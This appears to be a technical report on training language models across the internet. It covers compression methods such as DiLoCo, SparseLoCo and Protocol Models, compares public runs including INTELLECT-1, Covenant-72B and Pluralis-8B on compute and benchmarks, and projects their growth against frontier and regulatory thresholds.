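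DisTrO, short for Distributed Training Over-the-Internet, is Nous's name for its family of low-communication optimizers, which includes DeMo. In a preliminary report from August 2024, Nous said DisTrO cut communication by a factor of 857 for a 1.2-billion-parameter model.

### SparseLoCo

DeMo still synchronizes at every step, so high network latency slows each one. SparseLoCo, from Covenant AI, combines DiLoCo's infrequent synchronization with sparse, quantized messages. Covenant AI later used it to train Covenant-72B. Each replica computes its pseudo-gradient as in DiLoCo, multiplies its buffer by 0.95, adds the pseudo-gradient to it, and sends the buffer's largest entries at 2 bits each. The replicas average these messages and apply the result to the shared weights.

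This method has no outer momentum, which DiLoCo needs for good results. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, found that simply adding top-k to DiLoCo gave poor models. They suspected that the error-feedback buffer acts like momentum, since it also carries earlier updates forward. They tested this by giving each DiLoCo replica its own momentum and deleting that momentum's largest entries after every synchronization, as error feedback would. The loss was 2.761, against 2.760 for normal DiLoCo and 2.868 for DiLoCo without momentum.

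The team then compared the methods by training a 512-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens with 8 replicas. DiLoCo and SparseLoCo took 15 inner steps per round. The last column shows the message size multiplied by the number of synchronizations.

| Method | Loss | Message | Synchronizations | Total sent per replica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 2.69 | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2,500 GB |
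| DiLoCo | 2.76 | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB |
| DeMo, 0.78% of entries | 2.83 | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB |
| SparseLoCo, 3.12% of entries | 2.70 | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB |
| SparseLoCo, 0.78% of entries | 2.79 | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB |

The denser version of SparseLoCo nearly matches data-parallel training while sending about 890 times less data. DeMo does noticeably worse in this comparison than in its developers' own tests, where it beat ordinary training. The two teams used different data, training lengths and settings, and each had an interest in its own method, so the ranking needs independent testing.

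Compression also shortens the estimated upload time for household connections. At the same density, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would produce a message of about 23 gigabytes, which a 60 Mbps connection would upload in 50 minutes. Synchronizing every 15 steps over 235,000 steps would take about a year and a half of uploading, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 5,000 years for ordinary training. The calculation leaves out downloads and assumes that the loss stays good at a thousand times the scale of the test. It also assumes that the household can fit 671 billion weights in memory, which no ordinary home computer can.

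### Splitting the model among machines

All the methods so far require each replica to hold the whole model, and *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) argues that networks of individuals must split it for this reason. Training with AdamW takes about 12 bytes of memory per weight, 4 for the weight itself and 4 for each of two running averages. A model with 8.6 billion weights therefore needs about 103 gigabytes plus working space, while a powerful gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes.

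Pipeline parallelism splits a model by layers, with each machine holding a few consecutive layers, called a stage. The first machine runs a batch of text through its layers and sends the output, called activations, to the second, and so on until the last machine computes the loss. The machines then pass gradients back in reverse order, and each uses them to update its own layers. This lets a card with 24 gigabytes of memory help train a much larger model, but the machines have to send each other more data within every step.

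When a model is split into stages on different machines, slow links matter less as the model gets larger. For each token, a stage sends d activations, where d is the model's width. Most of its computation is multiplying by matrices whose dimensions grow in proportion to d, which takes on the order of d² operations. Doubling the width therefore doubles the data sent but quadruples the computation, so the same machine needs only half the bandwidth to stay equally busy. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) calls this the square-cube law, because for a whole batch, represented as a square matrix, data grows with the square of the matrix's size and computation with the cube. Data-parallel training doesn't get this benefit, because its gradient has one entry per weight and so also grows as d².

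A conventional pipeline would still work badly on volunteers' machines because, as in DiLoCo, one slow or crashed machine holds up the rest. SWARM therefore assigns several machines to every stage and builds a new route for each small batch. Programs that need no GPU choose a machine at each stage according to its measured speed, so one that is twice as fast gets twice as many batches. If a machine doesn't respond, the program sends the batch to another at the same stage. Machines periodically move from stages with little work to overloaded ones. A machine joining a stage downloads the current weights from others there, and training continues as long as every stage has at least one machine.

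Ryabinin and colleagues combined this with 8-bit compression to train a language model with 1 billion parameters on low-power GPUs, over connections slower than 200 Mbps. The model reused the same weights in several layers and would otherwise have had about 13 billion parameters. Reusing weights reduces the gradients that machines must average, so training this model is somewhat easier than training an ordinary 13-billion-parameter one.

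### Protocol Models

The square-cube law helps only gradually. In a model of width 5,120, a single 4,096-token text produces 671 megabits of activations at every stage boundary. Sending them at 200 Mbps takes more than 3 seconds, while a good consumer GPU finishes the computation in about 0.3 seconds.

Compressing activations is harder than compressing weight updates. Activations have less redundancy, and an error at one stage goes into the next stage's calculations, where it can grow with each layer. Error feedback can't repair this, because later layers have already used the wrong numbers. Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Subspace Networks*, tried top-k, quantization and low-rank approximation between stages, and none of them trained successfully at 100-fold compression. (Quantization could not even reach that rate, since a 16-bit number can shrink at most 16 times.)

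The Pluralis team's alternative, also known as Protocol Models, restricts the model so that its activations are compressible from the start. Each transformer layer adds its output to a running total, which begins as the embeddings, a list of numbers the model looks up for each token and position. The activations at any layer are therefore:

activations = embeddings + sum of what all earlier layers have added

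The team restricts the matrices that write to this total so that everything the layers add lies in a small space of, say, 40 dimensions instead of 4,096. The sender subtracts the fixed part of the embeddings and sends 40 coordinates per token. The receiver converts them back to 4,096 numbers and adds the fixed part, which it can look up itself. This loses no information, and the same method works for the gradients on the way back. The model may be less flexible, because its layers can add only vectors that lie in the small space.

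Ramasinghe and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 8 GPUs for 12 hours under three conditions:

| Connection | Tokens per second | Perplexity on WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| 80 Mbps, no compression | 36 | 601.84 |
| 80 Mbps, 100-fold compression | 592 | 23.01 |
| 100 Gbps, no compression | 603 | 23.08 |

They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model across 64 GPUs in four regions on three continents. It trained as fast as the same model in a single region, and 13 times faster than without compression.

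Later work found that the restriction reduces model quality. Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs*, added it to SparseLoCo with 8 replicas of a 512-million-parameter model, each split into 4 stages. With the number of training steps held fixed, compressing activations by 87.5 percent raised the loss by 3.8 percent, and compressing them by 99 percent raised it by 8.1 percent. By the rough conversion between loss and compute from the DiLoCo experiments, these increases are equivalent to needing about 2 and 5 times the compute, respectively. Ramasinghe and colleagues saw no such penalty when they gave a 640-million-parameter model equal training with and without compression.

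The difference may come from the long gaps between synchronizations. Obeidi and colleagues took 50 inner steps, and they argue that the bias from the restriction builds up over those steps. Their model was also only 1,536 wide, so only 16 coordinates per token remained at 99 percent.

Their remedy is to compress only where the connection is slow. A data center holds a complete replica and trains it without compression, while a group of small machines splits another replica between them. With half of the replicas uncompressed, the loss increases fell slightly, to 3.3 and 7.4 percent. In the team's simulation of a 70-billion-parameter model split into four stages, 87.5 percent compression kept the GPUs busy more than 97 percent of the time on links of 100 Mbps and above.

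### Node0 and Pluralis-8B

Pluralis first used its activation compression publicly in Node0, a 2025 run that *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) cites as evidence that split-model training over the internet works. Node0 had several machines at each stage, which had to keep their copies of the weights identical by averaging gradients at every step. They used PowerSGD, a method that approximates a large matrix as the product of two thin ones. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, two factors with 32 columns each hold 64 times fewer numbers. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) explains that, after this compression, the size of the messages mattered less than how often the machines had to stop and wait for them.

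Making low-rank exchanges less often can reduce the waiting. Jovanović, Iacob and colleagues (2026), in *Lordo*, did this on models with up to 720 million parameters. They cut traffic about tenfold compared with low-rank training that synchronizes at every step, and perplexity rose by less than 1 percent.

Pluralis used a different method for Node0's successor, Pluralis-8B, which ran on the company's Agora software from 14 May to 23 June 2026. Each machine updates its own copy of a stage using its own gradients. Every 20 steps, the machines at that stage average 5 percent of their weights in the background, a different 5 percent each time, so they average each weight once every 400 steps. This delay does less harm when averaging weights than when averaging gradients, because weights change slowly. When an average arrives, the machine adds only the correction, which preserves the progress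 it has made since sending its copy.

The model has 8.6 billion trainable parameters and would have about 12 billion without the activation restriction. It trained on 500 billion tokens, and Pluralis measured its training compute at 3.08 × 10^22 FLOP, about half of INTELLECT-1's total. Its 32 layers formed seven stages, and outside contributors could join only the middle five. Each machine in those stages held 4 layers, and the optimizer's running averages stayed in ordinary memory instead of on the GPU.

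330 contributor machines took part, with about 60 at any one time. Avraham and colleagues counted 669 arrivals and 607 departures. To avoid disturbing the others, a machine that arrived with outdated weights only received averages for 400 steps, then computed for another 100 without affecting the averages. Demand exceeded the places available, and Pluralis admitted 208 of the 612 internet addresses that sent requests.

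Contributors to Node0's successor needed a GPU with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of RAM and a 200 Mbps download speed. More than half of the machines had an RTX 4090 or 5090, which are gaming cards. But the median machine had 504 gigabytes of RAM and a 703 Mbps connection, which is closer to a rented server than a home PC. This shows that consumer GPUs can do the work, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary home computers and connections can.

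Pluralis-8B processed about 170,000 tokens per second, 63 percent of what a cluster of data center GPUs with the same rated computing speed would manage. Much of the gap comes from the middle stages, where GPUs were busy only 42 to 50 percent of the time. Pluralis kept more machines there than it needed so that the run wouldn't slow down when some left.

The 63 percent figure measures only speed, not any loss in model quality. The training loss ended at 2.41 and stayed slightly above that of a centralized comparison run. However, the comparison run used the same activation restriction and partial averaging, and it stopped at 27,000 of 60,000 steps. The comparison therefore shows the effect of unreliable machines and slow links, but not how much the restriction itself reduces quality at this size.

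The run also depended on Pluralis. It operated the first and last stages, which accounted for 30 percent of the pooled computing speed, and four machines in every middle stage. Only its machines calculated the averages, and its server decided who could join. Avraham and colleagues emphasize that no participant holds the complete model. This was true of the contributors, but Pluralis had machines at every stage and saved their weights to cloud storage, so it could have assembled the whole model.

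### Why reinforcement learning suits slow connections

Reasoning training uses reinforcement learning. A program scores the model's attempts at mathematics, programming and other problems with checkable answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

Generating an attempt takes much less communication than training on it. Each machine can work alone and sends back mostly text, perhaps 45 kilobytes for an attempt of 10,000 tokens. The machine also needs less memory, since it stores no gradients or optimizer averages. The large transfer is the new weights, which must be sent to every machine after the model changes.

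Asynchronous training keeps this transfer from holding up the work. In the simplest arrangement, the same chips alternate between generating a batch of attempts and training on it. An asynchronous system gives the two jobs to different machines, which work at the same time. The generators keep producing attempts with an older version of the model while the trainer computes new weights. On a slow network, the attempts may come from a model two or more updates old.

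Delay matters less here than it would for gradients, because a correct solution is still correct if a slightly older version of the model wrote it, whereas a gradient describes how to improve one particular version of the weights. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) tested delays of up to four updates on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the model's rewards rose just as they did without delay.

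### INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect applied this method in INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model it released in May 2025. The company started from QwQ-32B, an openly available reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. It prepared 285,000 problems, 259,000 in mathematics and 26,000 in programming, and ran its experiments over two weeks. Each update worked as follows:

1. The trainer, a cluster under Prime Intellect's control, sent the new weights to relay servers, from which contributors downloaded them.
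2. Contributors generated 16 attempts at each of 256 problems and uploaded them.
3. Trusted machines checked a sample of the work.
4. The trainer used the accepted attempts for eight optimizer steps and published new weights.

The weights were 62 gigabytes, and broadcasting them took 14 minutes on average. In the experiment with shorter answers, enough checked attempts for the next batch were ready about 22 minutes after a broadcast. The trainer also needed about 22 minutes per update, so its GPUs were rarely idle. The main experiment, with longer answers, took 29 minutes to collect a batch and 21 to train on it.

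Contributors did most of the computation, since generation took roughly 80 percent of the total. Jaghouar and colleagues report that generation used 4.5 times as many FLOP as training, and elsewhere give the ratio as about 4 to 1. They thank 18 contributors, most by online handle. Contributors' machines could differ in type and speed, and could leave at any time. The team says generation can run on consumer GPUs, but the 62 gigabytes of weights would need at least three 24-gigabyte cards.

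The training method works by comparing attempts at the same problem, so the model learns almost nothing if all 16 succeed or all 16 fail. The trainer then has to request more attempts, and harder problems will produce more failures. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore expect generation to take an even larger share of the compute, and argue that this could allow networks to train models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

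Whether INTELLECT-2 actually improved on its base model is open to dispute. Its developers present it as an improvement, and report these scores:

| Benchmark | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

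The largest gain, 2.2 points on AIME 2024, is smaller than the 3.3 points that each of the competition's 30 problems is worth, and the team gives no margin of error. The model's score for following instructions fell by nearly as much as its mathematics score rose, probably because the training covered only mathematics and programming. The model also did not learn to keep its reasoning to a requested length, one of the run's two goals.

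Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to QwQ-32B's extensive earlier reinforcement learning and suggest that a different base model would improve more. This is plausible, since rewards on the training problems rose during the run. The scores are still weak evidence that the model got better in general, but the timings are much stronger evidence that strangers' machines can supply most of the compute for this stage without leaving the trainer idle.

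The remaining 20 percent of the compute stayed in one trusted cluster, which limits how far this approach can scale. Jaghouar and colleagues suggest that several clusters could each train a copy of the model on different kinds of problems and merge the copies with DiLoCo, but they did not test this.

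## The public runs from INTELLECT-1 onward

INTELLECT-2's contributors improved a model that Alibaba had already trained. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, is harder to decentralize because the machines have to keep merging their work into one set of weights for weeks or months. Several groups have tried it in public since 2024. They count participants, tokens and working time differently, and a few of their published figures are inconsistent.

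### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect pre-trained INTELLECT-1 between 10 October and 22 November 2024. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) reports 30 independent compute providers, each of which lent at least one server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. The providers included companies such as Hugging Face and Arcee AI, along with individuals who appear in the acknowledgements only by online handle. Providers needed Prime Intellect's approval to join. The run started with 4 servers and peaked at 14, or 112 GPUs, across three continents.

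Every server held a full replica and used DiLoCo with 100 inner steps, which took about 38 minutes. The servers then averaged their pseudo-gradients, at 8 bits per number, by passing partial sums around a ring. A ring is only as fast as its slowest link, and link speeds sometimes dropped for no apparent reason. A background program therefore kept measuring the connections, which ranged from 500 megabits to 4 gigabits per second, and searched for the order of servers that made the slowest link as fast as possible. Distance still mattered a lot:

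| Location of the servers | Median synchronization | Share of time computing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% |

The last column is 38 minutes divided by the sum of 38 minutes and the synchronization time. Some intercontinental synchronizations took twice the median, and Jaghouar and colleagues elsewhere give 10 minutes as the average.

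These percentages leave out time lost between rounds. The final phase of training began at step 74,700, about 80 percent of the way through, which implies roughly 93,000 steps, or 930 rounds. At 46 minutes each, 930 rounds would take about 30 days, but the run lasted 42. Part of the difference probably comes from servers joining, since the others stopped for 30 to 60 minutes while each new one downloaded the model. Once, 4 of 12 servers dropped out at the same time, which disrupted training enough that the team went back to a saved copy of the model.

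The team compared the finished model with conventionally trained ones. The closest matches are two LLaMA models that Meta released in early 2023, because they also trained on a trillion tokens. The scores below are percentages on three multiple-choice tests. MMLU covers academic subjects, HellaSwag involves choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, and ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions.

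| Model | Parameters | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 7 billion | 35.1 | 78.2 | 50.4 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 37.5 | 72.3 | 52.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 46.9 | 81.1 | 56.1 |

A 10-billion-parameter model should score about halfway between the other two. INTELLECT-1 scores much closer to the smaller one on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, and below both on HellaSwag. It therefore performed roughly like a conventional model trained with 70 percent as much compute. That loss is tolerable, though the comparison can't separate the effect of the slow network from the effect of different training text.

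Prime Intellect and its partners later adapted the model for conversation, and that version scores much higher, at 49.9 on MMLU. However, the adaptation used outputs from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, so the improvement is not evidence about decentralized training.

### Nous Research and the unfinished Consilience

Nous Research first tested DisTrO publicly in the same year. According to its *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA*, the run trained a 15-billion-parameter language model with an early form of the company's Psyche software.

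Psyche, a more ambitious system, uses a program on the Solana blockchain as its coordinator. According to Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, this program keeps the list of participants, decides when each phase of training begins, and supplies the random numbers that determine who trains on which text. Participants send DeMo's compressed updates directly to one another at every step. Nous modified DeMo for Psyche so that nodes start the next step while the previous updates are still in transit. It also made nodes send only the sign of each selected coefficient, which cuts messages to less than a third of their earlier size. Newcomers can join at the start of each "epoch", a block of perhaps 500 steps.

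The first big run on Psyche began in spring 2025. Nous planned to train Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, on 20 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, that would have taken 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly half the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Although a blockchain program coordinated the training, participants needed permission to join this test network. Neither of Nous's main posts about the run gives the number of operators.

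Consilience almost certainly never finished. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) tested its last public version and list its training at 1.2 trillion tokens, 6 percent of the plan. They describe the run as ongoing, but the Psyche Foundation's model page suggests it stopped. The foundation last updated a 40-billion-parameter version on 14 August 2025, and its later uploads have only about 4 billion parameters. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* announces a move "from provability to performance", starting with small experiments to find a better mix of training text. The pace alone would have been a reason to stop. The run took about three and a half months to get from the initial weights to the last update, and at that rate the planned 20 trillion tokens would have taken nearly five years.

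Consilience performed poorly. It scored 24.2 percent on MMLU, where random guessing among the four answers scores 25 percent. INTELLECT-1, with a quarter of the parameters and about a fifth of the compute, beat it on all seven tests that Lidin and colleagues ran. Some of this is expected because Consilience's training stopped at 6 percent of its schedule. Nous also chose the training text for breadth, including many languages and a large amount of code, and said it was not aiming for benchmark scores. DeMo may have contributed, since it lagged in Covenant AI's earlier comparison of compression methods, but nobody has tested that at this size.

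Nous Research has since used the network for a smaller job. Its *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes a model that Psyche nodes in several data centers post-trained, meaning that they adapted an existing model for use as an assistant. As with INTELLECT-2, another organization had already paid for the pre-training.

### Covenant-72B

The largest completed run is Covenant-72B. Covenant AI organized it on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own token, TAO, and divides its work among competing projects called subnets. Training started on subnet 3 on 12 September 2025, and the team announced the finished model on 10 March 2026. The model has 72.7 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, so by the 6ND formula it took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is eight times INTELLECT-1's total and nearly five times the lower European threshold.

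Contributors didn't need anyone's permission to join. According to Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a newcomer only had to open an online storage folder and post its location and a read key on the blockchain. In practice, contributors also needed at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, among the most powerful chips on sale at the time. Cruz estimates in *Orion-100B* that renting such a server costs about $50 an hour, or $1,200 a day, and concludes that almost no one can join. Cruz runs a rival project, but the point is fair. A news post from the blockchain company BlockEden describes the contributors as anonymous miners (Bittensor's word for people who supply computing) on home internet connections, which is hard to reconcile with the hardware they needed.

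**How many operators there were.** Published counts range from about 20 to more than 70. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, writes of "~20 distinct peers", and the model card, Covenant AI's *Covenant-72B*, lists "20+ independent contributors". BlockEden's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) counts more than 70. Lidin and colleagues give the figures that reconcile them:

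- At most 20 peers could contribute to any one round. The average was 16.9.
- An average of 24.4 peers submitted work in each round, and the scoring software, Gauntlet, left out the rest.
- At least 70 different peer IDs contributed at some point in the run.

About 17 operators trained the model at any given time, and about 70 did over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues call 70 a lower bound because an ID on Bittensor can pass from one owner to another. The true number could also be lower, since one person might hold several IDs and an open network has no good way to rule that out. Nearly a third of the submissions in an average round never reached the model, so the network also used more compute than the formula gives.

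**Communication.** Each peer trained its own replica for 30 inner steps and then sent a SparseLoCo message. The method divides the pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 numbers and keeps the 64 largest in each. Every number it keeps takes 14 bits, 2 for the value and 12 for the position, so compared with 32-bit numbers the compression is:

4,096 × 32 ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

Because the peers synchronized only once every 30 steps, they sent about 4,400 times less data than they would have in ordinary data-parallel training. They exchanged messages through Cloudflare's storage service, so they didn't have to connect directly to each other. This made the network dependent on a single cloud company, even though it had no gatekeeper.

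Lidin and colleagues report an average of 70 seconds of communication for every 20 minutes of computing, which gives the usually quoted figure of 94.5 percent of time spent computing. They also say that each peer's connection stayed within 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, which is too slow for 70 seconds of communication. One compressed message is about 2 gigabytes, so a peer that downloads messages from 19 others receives 38 gigabytes, which takes ten minutes at 500 megabits per second. At 500 megabytes per second it takes 76 seconds, or about a minute with the average number of peers. The unit should probably be megabytes, in which case contributors needed connections of around 4 gigabits per second, as fast as the best links in INTELLECT-1. If megabits were correct, the peers would have spent only about 60 percent of their time computing.

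Like INTELLECT-1's percentages, the 94.5 percent describes a normal round, not the full time the run took. The model took 6,190 rounds, which at 21 minutes each comes to three months, about half the time between the launch and the announcement. Early on, Covenant AI reported that validators, the participants who score submissions and store the shared model, were running out of memory, causing peers to fall out of step. Early rounds were also longer, because Covenant AI shortened them as contributors became faster.

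**An estimated token count.** The total of 1.1 trillion tokens is itself an estimate. Contributors send only pseudo-gradients and can change their own code, so Covenant AI can't see how much text each has processed. It multiplies the number of active peers by the expected batch size, the text length and the number of steps, and then makes a correction for failed uploads. Without that correction, the published settings give:

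6,190 rounds × 16.9 peers × 30 steps × 192 texts × 2,048 tokens ≈ 1.23 trillion

The 12 percent difference is too small to matter for any legal threshold here. But INTELLECT-1's coordinator knew its D, while Covenant-72B's coordinator had to infer it.

Two conventional models are close enough in size for a useful comparison of quality: K2, an openly documented model from the LLM360 project, and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, from July 2023. Lidin and colleagues ran all three models through the same tests without giving them worked examples. The FLOP row uses the 6ND formula.

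| | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72.7 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| FLOP | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
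| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |

Covenant-72B does better in some of these comparisons and worse in others, mostly by small margins, and it used somewhat less compute. No earlier decentralized pre-training run had produced a model this close in performance to a conventional one of the same size.

The MMLU score, which most accounts of the run quote, deserves less weight than the other results. It was 62.5 before the last 14 billion tokens, about 1 percent of the total. The team then switched from web pages to a curated mixture, about a quarter of it instruction data, and the score rose to 67.1 while HellaSwag and PIQA fell slightly. Before the switch, Covenant-72B trailed both conventional models on MMLU by about 3 points. Using better text at the end is an ordinary, legitimate technique, but it means the lead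 on MMLU comes more from the choice of text than from the network. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in data and training recipes make the comparison imperfect.

After pre-training, the team adapted the model for conversation on another 14.8 billion tokens, using a conventional offline stage. The chat version follows instructions better than the two conventional chat models. It scores higher than K2's chat version on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students (26.3 percent against 19.1), but lower on simpler word problems (63.9 against 79.0) and on a harder version of MMLU (40.9 against 45.4).

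### Runs since March 2026

Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026 after a dispute over who controlled the network. Jacob Steeves, a Bittensor co-founder known online as Const, rebuilt subnet 3 under the name Teutonic. TAO Daily's *teutonic is live* quotes his promise for the new version: "We are going to train 1 Trillion [parameters]." BlockEden gave the date as mid to late May.

Training a dense model of that size at 20 tokens per parameter would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 250 times as much as Covenant-72B and above the American thresholds. A mixture-of-experts design or a shorter run would need less. The model that subnet 3 released in August has only 8.6 billion parameters.

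That model, Teutonic-I, also didn't come from the usual kind of joint training run. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a contest that ran from 2 June to 10 August. Each contributor downloaded the current best model, the champion, trained it alone by any method, and submitted the result as a challenger. An evaluator then measured the loss of both models on the same texts. The challenger became champion if its loss was lower by at least 0.0015, at a significance level of one in a thousand. Of 2,163 challengers, 203 succeeded, and the final release is the 191st champion.

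This arrangement avoids almost all of the communication problem because participants exchange only finished models. It works more like a relay than a pool of compute, so at any moment the model improves only as fast as the best single contributor can improve it. The 6ND formula doesn't apply, because each contributor chose its own text and training time, and the work of nearly 2,000 losing challengers left nothing in the final weights.

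Teutonic-I has about an eighth of Covenant-72B's parameters but scores higher on MMLU, at 75.3. It also averages 62.3 across 11 tests, compared with Covenant-72B's 57.6. Dendrite Holdings says nobody has independently reproduced the results. The model card doesn't identify the 12 datasets in the contest or indicate whether anyone checked them for test questions. A contributor who had trained on text resembling the tests could have raised the scores without otherwise improving the model. It seems safe to say that the contest produced a working small model, but its quality is uncertain.

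Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but its training barely began. Macrocosmos, the company behind Bittensor's subnet 9, split the model into 16 pipeline stages and ran each stage on three machines. Each of the 48 machines had one Nvidia A100 GPU, and they were spread across five American data centers. A restriction similar to Pluralis's made the activations sent between stages 64 times smaller, cutting them from 140.6 to 2.2 megabytes. Cruz reports that training ran at about 65 percent of the speed of the same GPUs in a single data center, and that the machines spent 82 percent of the time training and the rest synchronizing.

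Those are good results for a pipeline over the internet, and renting 16 such machines costs about $20 an hour, less than half the price of a Covenant-72B server. But the run stopped because of the cost after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant-72B's total, having used about 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP. At its average of 9,000 tokens per second, Orion-100B would have needed nearly four years to reach 1.1 trillion tokens. It also had no independent contributors, because Macrocosmos plans to open participation at a later stage. By the definition in the first section, the test was closer to multi-site training on rented machines.

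Reports of other Bittensor runs are less detailed. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, writes that Jon Durbin, the founder of Chutes, another subnet, demonstrated training a 176-billion-parameter model across four nodes. TAO Daily's *Bittensor Is About To Break Its Own AI Record Again* reported about 140 steps for that run, with plans for a trillion tokens. Covenant-72B took about 186,000 inner steps. Steeves also started a run with a 3-billion-parameter model that connected 128 machines, each with a different owner, according to TAO Daily's *128 Strangers, 5 Minutes, 5 TAO, One Model*. That is a large number of owners for one run, but the model was one twenty-fourth the size of Covenant-72B.

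These projects have shown that a pipeline with 100 billion parameters can train over the internet for two days, but none has shown that such a network can finish training a model of that size. Pluralis-8B finished training on its 500 billion tokens with hundreds of outside machines, but it used about a fifteenth of Covenant-72B's compute.

### The runs side by side

The table gives the compute from the 6ND formula, except for Pluralis-8B, where it is Pluralis's own measurement. The MMLU scores are from tests without worked examples, which is why INTELLECT-1's is lower than in the earlier table. (Dendrite Holdings doesn't state the test settings for Teutonic-I.)

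| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Who supplied the hardware | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 30 approved providers, at most 14 servers at once | 32.7 |
| Consilience (2025, unfinished) | 40 billion | 1.2 of 20 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants, number unknown | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B (2025–26) | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Open entry, at least 70 IDs, about 17 at once | 67.1 |
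| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | 330 contributor machines, about 60 at once, plus Pluralis's own | – |
| Orion-100B (2026, two-day test) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | Macrocosmos alone, 48 rented GPUs | – |
| Teutonic-I (2026, contest) | 8.6 billion | unknown | unknown | Open entry, contributors trained separately | 75.3 |

Covenant-72B's training compute was about a twentieth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. If Sacks is right that the leading models are near 10^27 FLOP, each used about 2,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B.

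Covenant-72B matches the ability of LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released two years and eight months earlier and which was not the best model available even then. Clark judged that Covenant-72B would have been pleasing to use in 2023 or 2024 but was a little old-fashioned by 2026. It also lacks the reasoning training behind much of the progress since LLaMA-2-70B, because the team kept only non-reasoning examples for the chat version. It is therefore at least three years behind the best models of December 2026.

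## How large these runs could become

A decentralized run much larger than Covenant-72B would need more chips, and a bigger model would also need stronger compression or faster connections to keep its replicas in sync. Epoch AI examined both limits in December 2025. It concluded that training over the internet is technically feasible even at the scale of the leading companies' largest runs, but that decentralized projects probably won't gather that much compute this decade.

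### What the connections allow

Epoch AI's estimate starts from INTELLECT-1, which saved bandwidth in only two ways: it took 100 inner steps between synchronizations and sent 8 bits per number. Sending 4 bits would halve the traffic, and sending only a quarter of the entries would cut it to an eighth. The same connections could then carry a model eight times larger. Developers usually increase the training text in proportion to the model, so this means 64 times the compute. Training while the updates travel, as in Streaming DiLoCo, would allow a model about twice as large again, for another factor of 4. Multiplied together, these steps give:

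6 × 10^22 × 64 × 4 ≈ 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP

That is just above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Nobody has combined all these techniques at that size, and Epoch AI expects some of them to fail.

Covenant-72B has since confirmed the part about model size. It has seven times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1, and its training run compressed messages more than four times as much as Epoch AI assumed. But it trained on almost the same amount of text as INTELLECT-1, so it used only eight times the compute. Training on more text would have required more time or more chips in each replica, but not faster connections.

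### How fast the runs are growing

The compute of decentralized projects has grown 600,000-fold since 2020, by Epoch AI's count, or about 20-fold a year. At the frontier, Epoch AI puts the growth at about fivefold a year, with a 90 percent range of 4 to 6. Decentralized runs were roughly 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs in late 2025. If both rates held, the gap would shrink by a factor of 20 ÷ 5 = 4 every year, and Epoch AI calculates that it would close in five and a half years. (A gap of exactly 1,000 would close in five, since 4^5 is 1,024. The longer figure is closer to the gap of about 1,700 between Consilience and xAI's Grok 4, the largest known run at 5 × 10^26 FLOP.)

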